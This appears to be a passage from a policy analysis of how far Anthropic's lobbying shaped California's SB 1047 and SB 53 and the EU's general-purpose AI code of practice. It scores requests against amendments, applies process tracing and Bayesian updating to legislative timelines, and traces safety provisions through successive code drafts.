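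Anthropic's proposed threshold for fine-tuning and the bill's are the same for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a model that cost $500 million, Anthropic's would have been $50 million and the bill's was $10 million. The bill also set a minimum amount of computing power. The final text matches Anthropic's request on outside testing, but Calvin's overview doesn't mention that change, so legislators may have made it on August 22 instead of August 15.

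### Changes that Anthropic had not requested

A score based on Anthropic's list leaves out everything else that legislators changed. Some of those changes made the bill stricter. The earlier text had the Frontier Model Division issue nonbinding guidance for auditors, but the August amendments required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules. The amendments also added civil penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented a company's compliance. An exemption for harms caused with publicly available information became narrower, applying only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information. It would not cover harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

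Other changes helped developers. A developer would be responsible only for harms that its model had caused or "materially enabled", and someone who fine-tuned a model would take on a developer's duties only if their own fine-tuning passed the threshold. Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Anthropic had criticised the old phrase in its letter, but replacing it everywhere was not one of the fifteen requests. Mozilla, together with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, had complained that the definition of "reasonable assurance" was open-ended and asked legislators to develop it further.

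The other changes were mostly institutional. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, moved to the University of California. Between June and the final text, legislators also moved up the first mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026, possibly before Anthropic wrote its letter.

Wiener had already planned much of the August package, at least in outline, when Anthropic's letter arrived. The June committee analysis lists his commitments to move CalCompute into the state's university system, define the board more fully, refine the exemption for public information and restructure enforcement. The package included changes on all four, and of these Anthropic had asked only for changes to enforcement.

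The auditor rules moved the bill away from what Anthropic wanted. In his August letter, Amodei warned that they could bring back some pre-harm enforcement, since auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague duty of reasonable care. Anthropic thought this unlikely but found the text ambiguous. Adding the auditor rules to the list as a sixteenth item and counting them as a failure lowers the score from 53% to 50%.

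### "Halfway" or 72%

Samin's one unmet request was for more time to report incidents. Amodei listed three problems that legislators had not addressed: the reporting deadline, the customer checks and the whistleblower protections. The final text supports Amodei on the customer checks, which still had their own section and penalties. He overstated slightly on whistleblowers, because the amendments lightened the rules for contractors.

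Samin therefore either counted the customer checks as at least partly met or did not count them as a separate request. One possible explanation is that his nine requests are the nine minor ones, which score 5 out of 9 in the table. A more generous coder could raise that score. The $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the removal of deletion as a named remedy are both close enough to what Anthropic asked for to count as met. The request about military operations could count as partly met, because the final text exempts work whose federal contract strictly conflicts with the bill's requirements. Those changes would produce Samin's exact tally of five met, three partly met and one unmet (the reporting deadline). The match may be a coincidence, since there are many ways to reduce fifteen requests to nine.

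Applying the same generosity to the main requests means counting the limits on penalties and the end of the Frontier Model Division as fully met. The scores then depend on both the coding and the choice of requests:

| Requests counted | Coding in the table above | Generous coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six main requests | 50% | 67% |
| Nine minor requests | 56% | 72% |
| All fifteen, equally weighted | 53% | 70% |
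| All fifteen, with half the weight on pre-harm enforcement and the Frontier Model Division | 52% | 83% |
| The letter's three broad complaints | 44% | 78% |

The last row uses Anthropic's own grouping. Before its detailed list, the letter named three types of provision that Anthropic wanted removed or modified: broad pre-harm enforcement, new state agencies and powers, and provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes. The third type included the pricing rule, the customer checks and some of the labour provisions. Of these, legislators dropped only the pricing rule. Grouping requests this way can hide failures such as the customer checks, which count as a failure in the full list but here fall under a complaint that legislators partly addressed.

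With the stricter coding, every way of grouping and weighting the requests gives a score near one half. With the generous coding, the scores range from 67% to 83%. Most of the gap between Amodei and Samin could therefore come from how they treated requests that legislators met in part. Grouping and weighting matter more under the generous coding because it counts Anthropic's biggest requests as complete successes but still counts the customer checks and whistleblower rules as failures.

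Both men had reasons to prefer their own figure. A modest score helped explain why Anthropic still did not formally support the bill, while a high one strengthened Samin's argument that the company had withheld its support despite getting nearly everything it wanted. Neither figure is unreasonable, but 72% is no more objective than "halfway", even though it looks more precise.

The business lobby rated the same amendments much lower. On August 23, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter to the Assembly arguing that the amendments had failed to address "the vast majority" of the bill's core problems. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later said that they had "merely touched on certain problems on the periphery". The amendments did little or nothing to resolve the groups' main complaints, which were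 about developers' liability for what others did with their models, the customer checks, the shutdown requirement and vague drafting.

### Who else wanted the same changes

A match between Anthropic's requests and the bill's amendments can be weak evidence of the company's influence, as the penalty for perjury shows. The bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the penalty, and they did. But CalChamber (2024) had already objected to it in April, more than three months before Anthropic's letter. In June the startup investor Y Combinator made the same objection in a letter signed by more than 100 startups, according to Silicon Republic. The trade association Chamber of Progress argued, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that threats of perjury would make developers flee the state. If any one of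 these complaints was enough to get the penalty removed, Anthropic's request made no difference, though the table still gives the company full marks for it.

CalChamber's April objections also covered the deletion of models and the size of the civil penalties, which could reach 30% of a model's development cost for repeat violations. Since March, its coalition had objected to making developers determine that a model was safe before training it, in letters published by CalChamber (2024) and the trade association SIIA (2024). In its August letter, CCIA named the timing of training as one of the few concerns the amendments had touched on.

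Other critics shared Anthropic's reasoning but did not ask for the same changes. Meta also thought the field too unsettled for such rules, and complained that the bill required companies to meet "standards that don't exist", in a letter described in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point about the tests and standards the bill would need in a letter to the Assembly's speaker. That letter came too late to influence the package, since it refers to one that members of Congress sent to Newsom on August 15. An earlier letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on August 7, was in time, but it focused on the harm the bill might do to open-source AI and to California's economy.

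OpenAI opposed the bill in August, but Senator Wiener said its letter did not criticise a single provision (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If so, the letter contained none of the fifteen requests. Google also opposed the bill, but none of the fifteen can be traced to Google by name.

Altogether, eight of Anthropic's requests overlap at least partly with other people's:

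| Anthropic's request | Who else raised the issue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perjury | CalChamber, Y Combinator and startups, Chamber of Progress | Met |
| Uniform pricing | Startups and larger companies, according to Calvin | Met |
| Pre-harm enforcement | CalChamber, on the size of penalties; Meta, on the lack of standards | Partly met |
| Frontier Model Division | Unnamed "stakeholders", according to Calvin | Partly met |
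| Testing plans | The coalition led by CalChamber | Partly met |
| Fine-tuning threshold | The open-source community, according to Wiener and Calvin | Partly met |
| Deletion of models | CalChamber | Partly met |
| Customer checks | CalChamber | Unmet |

Only Anthropic seems to have asked for the other seven: the reasonable care factors, the limits on whistleblowing, the fix for outside testing, the definition of critical harm, the published protocol, the contractor rules and the reporting deadline. This is tentative, because a lobbyist could have made the same request in a meeting without leaving a public record. Shared wording can also suggest a match where there is none. CalChamber complained of a "catch-22" in the bill, and Anthropic used the same word a month later for a different problem. CalChamber objected that, to qualify for an exemption, developers had to certify a model as harmless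 before training it. The privacy committee solved this in June by abolishing the exemption. Anthropic was concerned that the rules might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it.

Legislators met 3.5 of Anthropic's seven solo requests (50%), counting partly met ones as half, and 4.5 of the eight shared ones (56%). If they had mostly been responding to the number of lobbies that complained, the shared requests should have done much better. The customer checks, for example, stayed in the bill even though both Anthropic and the state's main business lobby opposed them. With only fifteen requests the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that Anthropic succeeded only where others asked for the same thing.

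The best evidence of influence is a request that only Anthropic made and that legislators granted in nearly the same words. Anthropic asked for a clause making the quality of a developer's protocol "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care.'" The final text lists considerations for deciding this, and the first is "the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol." The drafters probably took the idea from Anthropic, unless both were working from an earlier proposal that never became public. The request was also important, because linking a company's liability to its protocol was central to Anthropic's plan. The $10 million fine-tuning threshold is similar evidence. Many people wanted to protect open-source developers, but legislators are unlikely to have arrived at the same figure as Anthropic independently.

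The published protocol is a weaker case for crediting Anthropic, even though nobody else seems to have asked for it. The earlier text required developers to file their protocols with the Frontier Model Division. Once legislators abolished the division, the protocols had to go somewhere else, and Calvin presents publication as a consequence.

The two amendments that got the most attention have good explanations other than Anthropic's influence. Wiener had already promised to restructure enforcement. Pluribus News noted that removing the Frontier Model Division would probably make the bill cheaper, which mattered because California was short of money. The appropriations committee might well have removed this new state office without prompting from Anthropic.

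### Strategic requests and Wiener's credit

If Anthropic padded its list so that it had something to give up, all these scores are too low. On the ten-point scale, the July bill was a 10, Anthropic's stated position was a 4, and the outcome was a 7, so Anthropic got half of the change it asked for. If it would have been content with a 6, it got three of the four points it wanted, or 75%.

Amodei's August letter provides some evidence for this. He wrote that the burdens from the customer checks, the reporting deadline and the whistleblower rules were "likely to be manageable". If Anthropic could accept all three, it may have objected to them partly so that it could concede these points later. But Amodei may also have been making the best of a defeat, and he still urged the state to be careful in these areas.

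A lobby can also ask for less than it wants, leaving out demands that seem hopeless or that other groups are already making, and its score will then be too high. Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove the mandatory audits or the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, perhaps because it had no objection to them. CalChamber did ask legislators to remove the shutdown requirement, and its score was lower because they kept it.

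Wiener's statement that he had accepted some of Anthropic's amendments is the most direct evidence that its requests had an effect, but it does not distinguish their effect from that of other people's requests. He added that he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", which suggests that he would have heard many of the same concerns without the company. Silicon Republic's headline credited only Anthropic, but the article's first sentence credited "Anthropic and others". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told Pluribus News that the amendments reflected "months" of discussion with industry, startups and academics, although Anthropic's letter was only 23 days old at the time.

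Wiener had good reason to publicize Anthropic's part in the changes. But he would have gained little by crediting CalChamber for the perjury amendment, even if its April objection persuaded him, because CalChamber was still trying to defeat the bill.

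## Tracing how SB 53 was narrowed and endorsed

Scoring SB 1047 against each request in Anthropic's 2024 letter can't show how a request got into a bill. Process tracing sometimes can, by checking a causal claim against the sequence of events. It suits SB 53 because legislators rewrote that bill in dated steps over about two months, and committee staff described most of the changes.

### How process tracing tests a claim

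If Anthropic's lobbying put a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents into SB 53, some evidence of that is almost certain to exist. For example, Anthropic must have wanted the deadline before it appeared in the bill. Political scientists call checking for such evidence a "hoop test". A claim that fails the test is almost certainly false, but passing proves little because many false claims would pass too.

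Other evidence would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as an email in which Wiener's staff paste Anthropic's wording into a draft. Finding such a "smoking gun" would nearly prove the claim, but not finding one would barely weaken it, because most lobbying leaves no such email that outsiders can see.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a piece of evidence should count:

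P(claim, given the evidence) = P(claim) × P(evidence if true) / [P(claim) × P(evidence if true) + P(not claim) × P(evidence if false)]

Suppose a researcher starts by giving the claim a 30% chance. The researcher then finds evidence that had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The new probability is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.27/0.48, which is about 56%. Evidence that was three times as likely under the claim has made it only slightly more likely than not. With the same 30% start, a typical hoop test and a typical smoking gun work out as follows:

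| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Claim's chance if found | Claim's chance if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% | 6% |
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.6 | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |

The inputs are guesses. The hardest to guess is usually the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, because it requires thinking about who else could have produced the same result. Researchers also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If Anthropic and Wiener's office both say they worked together, their statements are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because the two were allies on this bill and both gain from the story.

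### From the working group to the signature

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in Transformer.

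SB 53 is older than the group's final report. The Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28, 2025 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025). At that point, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster CalCompute. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents came later, in the Assembly.

| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 28 | The Senate passes an early version, 37–0 |
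| June 17 | The working group publishes its final report |
| July 7 | Anthropic publishes a proposal for transparency rules |
| July 8 | The amended bill requires published safety protocols and incident reports within 15 days |
| July 16 | The Assembly's privacy committee takes up amendments adding audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold |
| August 11 | OpenAI writes to Newsom about state AI rules |
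| August 29 | The appropriations committee removes the audits and raises the threshold to $500 million |
| September 5 | Wiener rewrites much of the bill |
| September 8 | Anthropic endorses it |
| September 12 | The Assembly passes it, 57–7 |
| September 13 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs it |

The Assembly count comes from the San Francisco Public Press. Senate staff had printed the Assembly vote as 45–7 before the roll call was available. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) confirms the final Senate vote.

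The July 16 amendments are important for judging what happened afterwards. They appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for that day's hearing. The July 8 text required no audits and left the penalty amounts blank. In committee, Wiener agreed to annual third-party audits from 2030 and to specific penalties. He also agreed to require developers to tell law enforcement about imminent threats within 24 hours and to disclose the capability levels they considered dangerous.

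The audits were therefore in the bill for only about six weeks. Comparing the mid-July text with the final law shows that legislators removed one of the bill's main safeguards, but starting from the July 8 text misses this because the audits had not yet been added. The San Francisco Public Press traced the $10 million maximum fine to "the original draft", but the July 8 text contained no figure.

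### What legislators took out

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill again on September 11. The staff analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns".

Several of these changes weakened oversight of developers. They removed the independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of publishing assessments of the risks from models they used internally, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The disclosure rules became simpler, and a false statement no longer broke the law if the developer had made it reasonably and in good faith.

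Other changes reduced the bill's reach. The higher revenue threshold freed developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million from the bill's strictest duties. The attorney general could no longer change by regulation which developers the bill covered, and the Department of Technology would only advise the legislature on such changes. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The bill gained exemptions for lawful activity by the federal government and for information available elsewhere in much the same form. It also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

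The bill's definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The September 5 version required a report only if the theft led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

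A few of the September changes made the bill stricter. It now defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 100. The $100 million threshold had exempted smaller companies that trained a frontier model, but the changes required them to publish a basic report on the model and report safety incidents.

The lower casualty figure is one of the few edits with a visible history. At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from, said that it seemed like a lot, and suggested continuing the conversation. The rewrite then lowered it to 50. This sequence doesn't prove that her questions led to the change, but it is the kind of evidence used in process tracing.

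### Who wanted the cuts

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic provided "technical assistance" and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits and why, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said he couldn't remember many of the details. Possible explanations for the edits therefore have to be checked against the dates and the texts.

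The working group's advice explains the July versions of the bill well. In its report, the group called for transparency about safety practices, reports of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations, and by mid-July the bill had all of them. But the group's advice doesn't explain why legislators removed the audits, which committee staff had presented as a way to carry it out. The group also didn't recommend a revenue threshold. It called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a powerful model.

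Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer. The appointment came after the report and is weak evidence of how three academics and former officials reached their conclusions in early 2025. Critics may still see it as a sign that the company influenced the working group.

Pressure from the trade groups could explain some of the cuts. The July analysis had named them as the bill's opponents, so the phrase "opposition concerns" seems to refer to them, if the staff meant it literally. In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked legislators for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks and transparency reports. They still called the $1 million fine excessive, which is consistent with their having got part of what they wanted.

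The $500 million threshold is harder to credit to these groups. They argued that the bill should regulate risky models regardless of who built them, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Raising the threshold moved the bill further from that position. Some of their members may have privately wanted a higher threshold, but the claim that the groups caused the change fails a hoop test based on their public statements.

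OpenAI plausibly influenced at least one edit. According to Transformer, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter on August 11 asking him to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident reporting rules in place of the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. The July summary of the reporting rules mentions no such arrangement. OpenAI got much less than it asked for, and nothing on the European code, but after its letter the bill became closer to what it wanted. KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement also links to a Politico Pro story about the September 5 rewrite, and the story's web address refers to apparent input from OpenAI and others.

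The governor's office could have wanted the same edit. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) praises only a few provisions individually, and this is one of them. Newsom also had more leverage than any lobby, because he had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation." Wiener had good reason to flatter the governor at a signing, but together with Mebust's account, his thanks are good evidence that Newsom's staff helped shape the text. If they did, a lobby could have changed the bill by persuading them, without speaking to Wiener.

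The cost to the state may also explain some of the changes. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports and enforce the bill. Moving the reports to another office and dropping the attorney general's rulemaking would have reduced the department's work, though the other office would need money too. The cost to the state doesn't explain why the audits were dropped, because the audit requirement applied to developers.

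Anthropic's "technical assistance" could mean anything from answering questions about how companies test models to proposing legal text. Mebust didn't say when the company gave this help or which provisions it concerned. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, as saying that the company had worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards". It also quotes Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, as saying that her group was "incredibly proud" to have worked with Wiener and Newsom. Both statements are probably true, but neither identifies a change that the speaker's organisation brought about.

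The endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't ask for two of the cuts. Legislators had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope. In its endorsement, Anthropic urged California to go further in future by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules. It would be odd for a company to lobby for two changes and then publicly regret them within days. But the text was nearly final by then, so Anthropic risked little by asking for stricter rules.

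As the San Francisco Public Press noted, nobody in the Capitol has taken credit for removing the audits. Anthropic, TechNet and the governor's office have not publicly explained the removal either. The best guess is that Wiener dropped the audits to reduce industry opposition, the risk of a veto, or both.

### Anthropic's old requests in the new law

SB 53 includes several things Anthropic (2024) asked for in its letter on SB 1047, but leaves out the one the company considered most important.

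| Feature | When it entered SB 53 | Anthropic's position | Other people's positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety frameworks with contents the state does not prescribe | By July 8 | Requested in 2024 | The working group favoured transparency; several developers already had frameworks |
| 15 days to report incidents | By July 8 | Requested in 2024 | Trade groups wanted more flexibility |
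| Revenue threshold | July 16, at $100 million; $500 million from August 29 | Proposed $100 million on July 7 | The working group and trade groups objected to thresholds based on size |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | September 5 | Requested in 2024 | Trade groups opposed special whistleblower rules for AI |
| Exemption for lawful federal activity | By September 5 | Requested something similar in 2024 | Unclear |
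| Liability linked to the quality of a framework | Never | Requested in 2024 | The working group hardly discussed liability |

SB 53's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks closely matches Anthropic's request, but it is weak evidence that the company's lobbying shaped the bill. In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety plan but not to "prescribe or enforce what is in it". SB 53 follows this approach. It lists topics that a framework must address, leaves the answers to the developer, and penalises developers that break their own frameworks. But the working group had also recommended transparency, and Newsom's veto had shown that a more demanding bill could fail. The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the requirement reflected the group's report and companies' existing voluntary commitments. A bill built on those sources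 would probably have looked much the same without Anthropic's lobbying.

The reporting deadline is better evidence. In 2024, legislators kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline despite Anthropic's request for a longer one, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had already passed that state's legislature, also set 72 hours. Yet Wiener's new bill gave developers the 15 days Anthropic had wanted. That deadline was already in the July 8 text, one day after Anthropic published its transparency proposal, so the proposal is unlikely to have been the source. The source could have been the 2024 letter or later conversations.

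Another possible source of the 15-day deadline is the EU's AI Act, which committee staff name among the inspirations for SB 53. It gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. The numerical example at the start of this section can serve as a rough model. If Anthropic's request was the cause, a 15-day deadline was very likely (0.9). If not, Wiener might still have chosen 15 days, with a probability of perhaps 0.3. These figures give the 56% chance calculated above that the request was the cause. If the European precedent raises the second probability to 0.5, that chance falls to 44%.

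The revenue threshold is the strongest documentary evidence of Anthropic's influence on SB 53. The July analysis describes $100 million in annual revenue as "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic", with a footnote to the company's proposal of July 7. The other obvious sources, the working group and the trade groups, would not have led legislators to this threshold, because both opposed judging developers by their size. Staff might have chosen the figure themselves and cited Anthropic for support, but that is a less natural reading of a footnote to a company document published only nine days earlier.

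Legislators raised the $100 million revenue threshold to $500 million after only six weeks, but they kept the principle of a threshold, which Anthropic praised in its endorsement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted the increase. The San Francisco Public Press counted it among the five Bay Area companies that the final bill covered, so the higher threshold didn't exempt it and could only help smaller competitors. But Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, which would be a reason to accept the change once others had proposed it.

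The contractor rule and the federal exemption both appeared late, while Anthropic was helping Wiener's office or soon after. Anthropic also seems to have been the only organisation to publicly request either change in 2024. Both therefore pass the hoop test. But the trade groups' broader complaint, that California law already protected whistleblowers well enough, could also have led Wiener to drop contractors. Federal exemptions are common in state law, and a careful drafter might have added this one unprompted.

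The liability proposal helps to separate Anthropic's influence from the working group's. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this had contributed materially to the harm. The company called this "the core of the proposal". According to Transformer, the working group's report contained no serious discussion of liability. SB 53 should therefore have had a liability clause if Senator Scott Wiener had used the letter as his template, but not if he had used the report. His office stated that the bill imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, which is evidence that he used the report.

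Anthropic may no longer have been asking for liability by then. Its endorsement suggested three improvements to SB 53, and liability wasn't one of them. The law may still have some of the effect Anthropic had wanted, because, as Transformer pointed out, judges could use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in 2024, when it described such plans as public records of what companies considered a reasonable standard.

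### Whether the endorsement helped the bill become law

Anthropic announced its support on Monday, September 8, the first working day after the rewrite. The timing is equally consistent with Wiener having made edits in exchange for the endorsement and with Anthropic having waited to see a nearly final text before committing itself, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

The company's support was certainly prominent. The September 11 analysis lists more than 50 supporters, but Anthropic's is the only supporting letter that it quotes. For legislators worried about the effect on industry, a letter from a developer that the bill would regulate was probably more useful than another one from a safety group. (Senate staff left Anthropic off their own list of supporters, which they had verified on September 9, the day after the announcement. Such lists can lag behind events even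 when the event is front-page news in the field.)

The endorsement is unlikely to have decided the outcome in the legislature. The bill passed with 16 votes more than the 41 it needed in the Assembly and eight more than the 21 it needed in the Senate, so the endorsement would have changed the result only if it won over at least 17 Assembly members or nine senators. The bill was also popular before Anthropic endorsed it. Two Assembly committees passed it 12–0 and 10–0 in July, the second when the bill was about to gain audits and higher fines.

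The governor's decision was less certain, but in the days before the endorsement, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. If he was right, the endorsement could have raised the chance by at most 25 percentage points. But Ball may already have allowed for Anthropic's likely support, in which case this limit doesn't hold. The 75% figure is also one person's estimate, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the bill's prospects.

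Newsom did not mention Anthropic in his own explanations. His signing message credits the working group's report with providing "a roadmap" and stresses the need to align with any future federal standards. At an event in New York on September 24, he said that a bill on his desk struck the right balance, and added, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." His office declined to say which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He named no AI company in those remarks. *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that he named Fei-Fei Li, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley as partners.

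This silence is only weak evidence that the endorsement didn't matter, because a governor gains little by crediting a company for the law that regulates it. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Newsom would leave Anthropic out of his message if the endorsement had swayed him, and a 97% chance if it hadn't. Someone who was 30% confident that it had swayed him should then become 28% confident.

Newsom's stated reasons may not fully explain his decisions. When he vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the most expensive and largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, yet he signed it. He may have changed his mind after reading the report. But Times of San Diego (2025) and Transformer both attributed the 2024 veto to industry pressure,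 which had eased by 2025. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered as opposing SB 1047. The September 11 analysis of SB 53 lists nine opponents, including those that would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended further.

Newsom also had political reasons to sign. Transformer noted that most Democratic voters in California distrusted AI developers, that he might run for president in 2028, and that rejecting a bill based on his own experts' report would have been awkward. One reason not to sign was that he needed money from the technology industry, according to Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill. Any of these could have mattered more to Newsom than one company's support.

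Anthropic's endorsement could still have made the decision safer for Newsom. If he worried about harming the AI industry, he could point to a fast-growing San Francisco developer that wanted the law and said it already followed most of it. Clark publicly thanked Newsom for his "serious and substantive engagement" on AI policy, which suggests that the two sides had been in contact. KQED wrote on the day of the endorsement that it might help convince the governor, but Newsom did not mention it when he explained why he signed.

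## The EU code of practice: successive drafts and company practice as a model

Legislators rewrote SB 53 mostly in private, while its supporters and opponents argued in public. For the EU's code of practice, the drafters published three drafts before the final text, so anyone can see what changed, but most of the comments they received are not public. Anthropic may have shaped the code more through its own safety policy than through anything its lobbyists asked for.

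### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code explains how. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, organised the work but left the writing to 13 independent experts, who chaired or vice-chaired four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The others covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome.

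| Stage | Published | Written responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation before drafting | July 30, 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 336 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 158 general forms, plus 107 on risk assessment |
| Final code | July 10, 2025 | – |

The figures for the third draft come from a researcher's request for the Commission's files, published on AsktheEU. In its closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 responses to the three drafts. It probably counted each working group's form separately, since its response total is much higher than the table's.

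Model providers had more access than other participants. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on September 30, 2024, but providers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling providers the code's "main addressees". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that 15 US companies, including Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Other participants had to submit questions through an app and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got a separate workshop only after the third draft.

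The process was least visible at the end. In the four months between the third draft and the final code, the drafters published nothing and dropped several safety provisions. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that experts in the working groups noticed a loss of transparency around the time of the third draft. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the work was ending.

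### Following safety provisions through the drafts

Some of Microsoft's and Google's requests are public because Germany's lobbying register publishes position papers that companies send to the federal government. Microsoft sent papers to the economics ministry on February 10 and April 8, 2025, according to its register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025). The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, and Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) respond to the second draft. Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), responds to the third.

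| Provision | First draft | Third draft | Final code | Known requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External evaluation before release | Required | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exemptions | Microsoft and Google opposed a requirement |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the required list of risks | Optional | Not on the required list | Microsoft and Google wanted it to be optional |
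| Harmful manipulation | On the required list | On the required list | On the required list | Microsoft wanted it to be optional |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents and near-misses | Deadlines for serious incidents | Microsoft wanted near-misses dropped |
| Assessments of whether safety plans are adequate | Yearly | Included one early in a model's development | Removed | Microsoft wanted the early one removed |
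| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | Ban on retaliation | Removed as a separate commitment | None in these three papers |

External evaluation drew the most direct opposition but stayed in the code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Google objected that mandatory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft objected in February to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access. In April it asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and to have the code encourage it only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and the provider could find qualified assessors.

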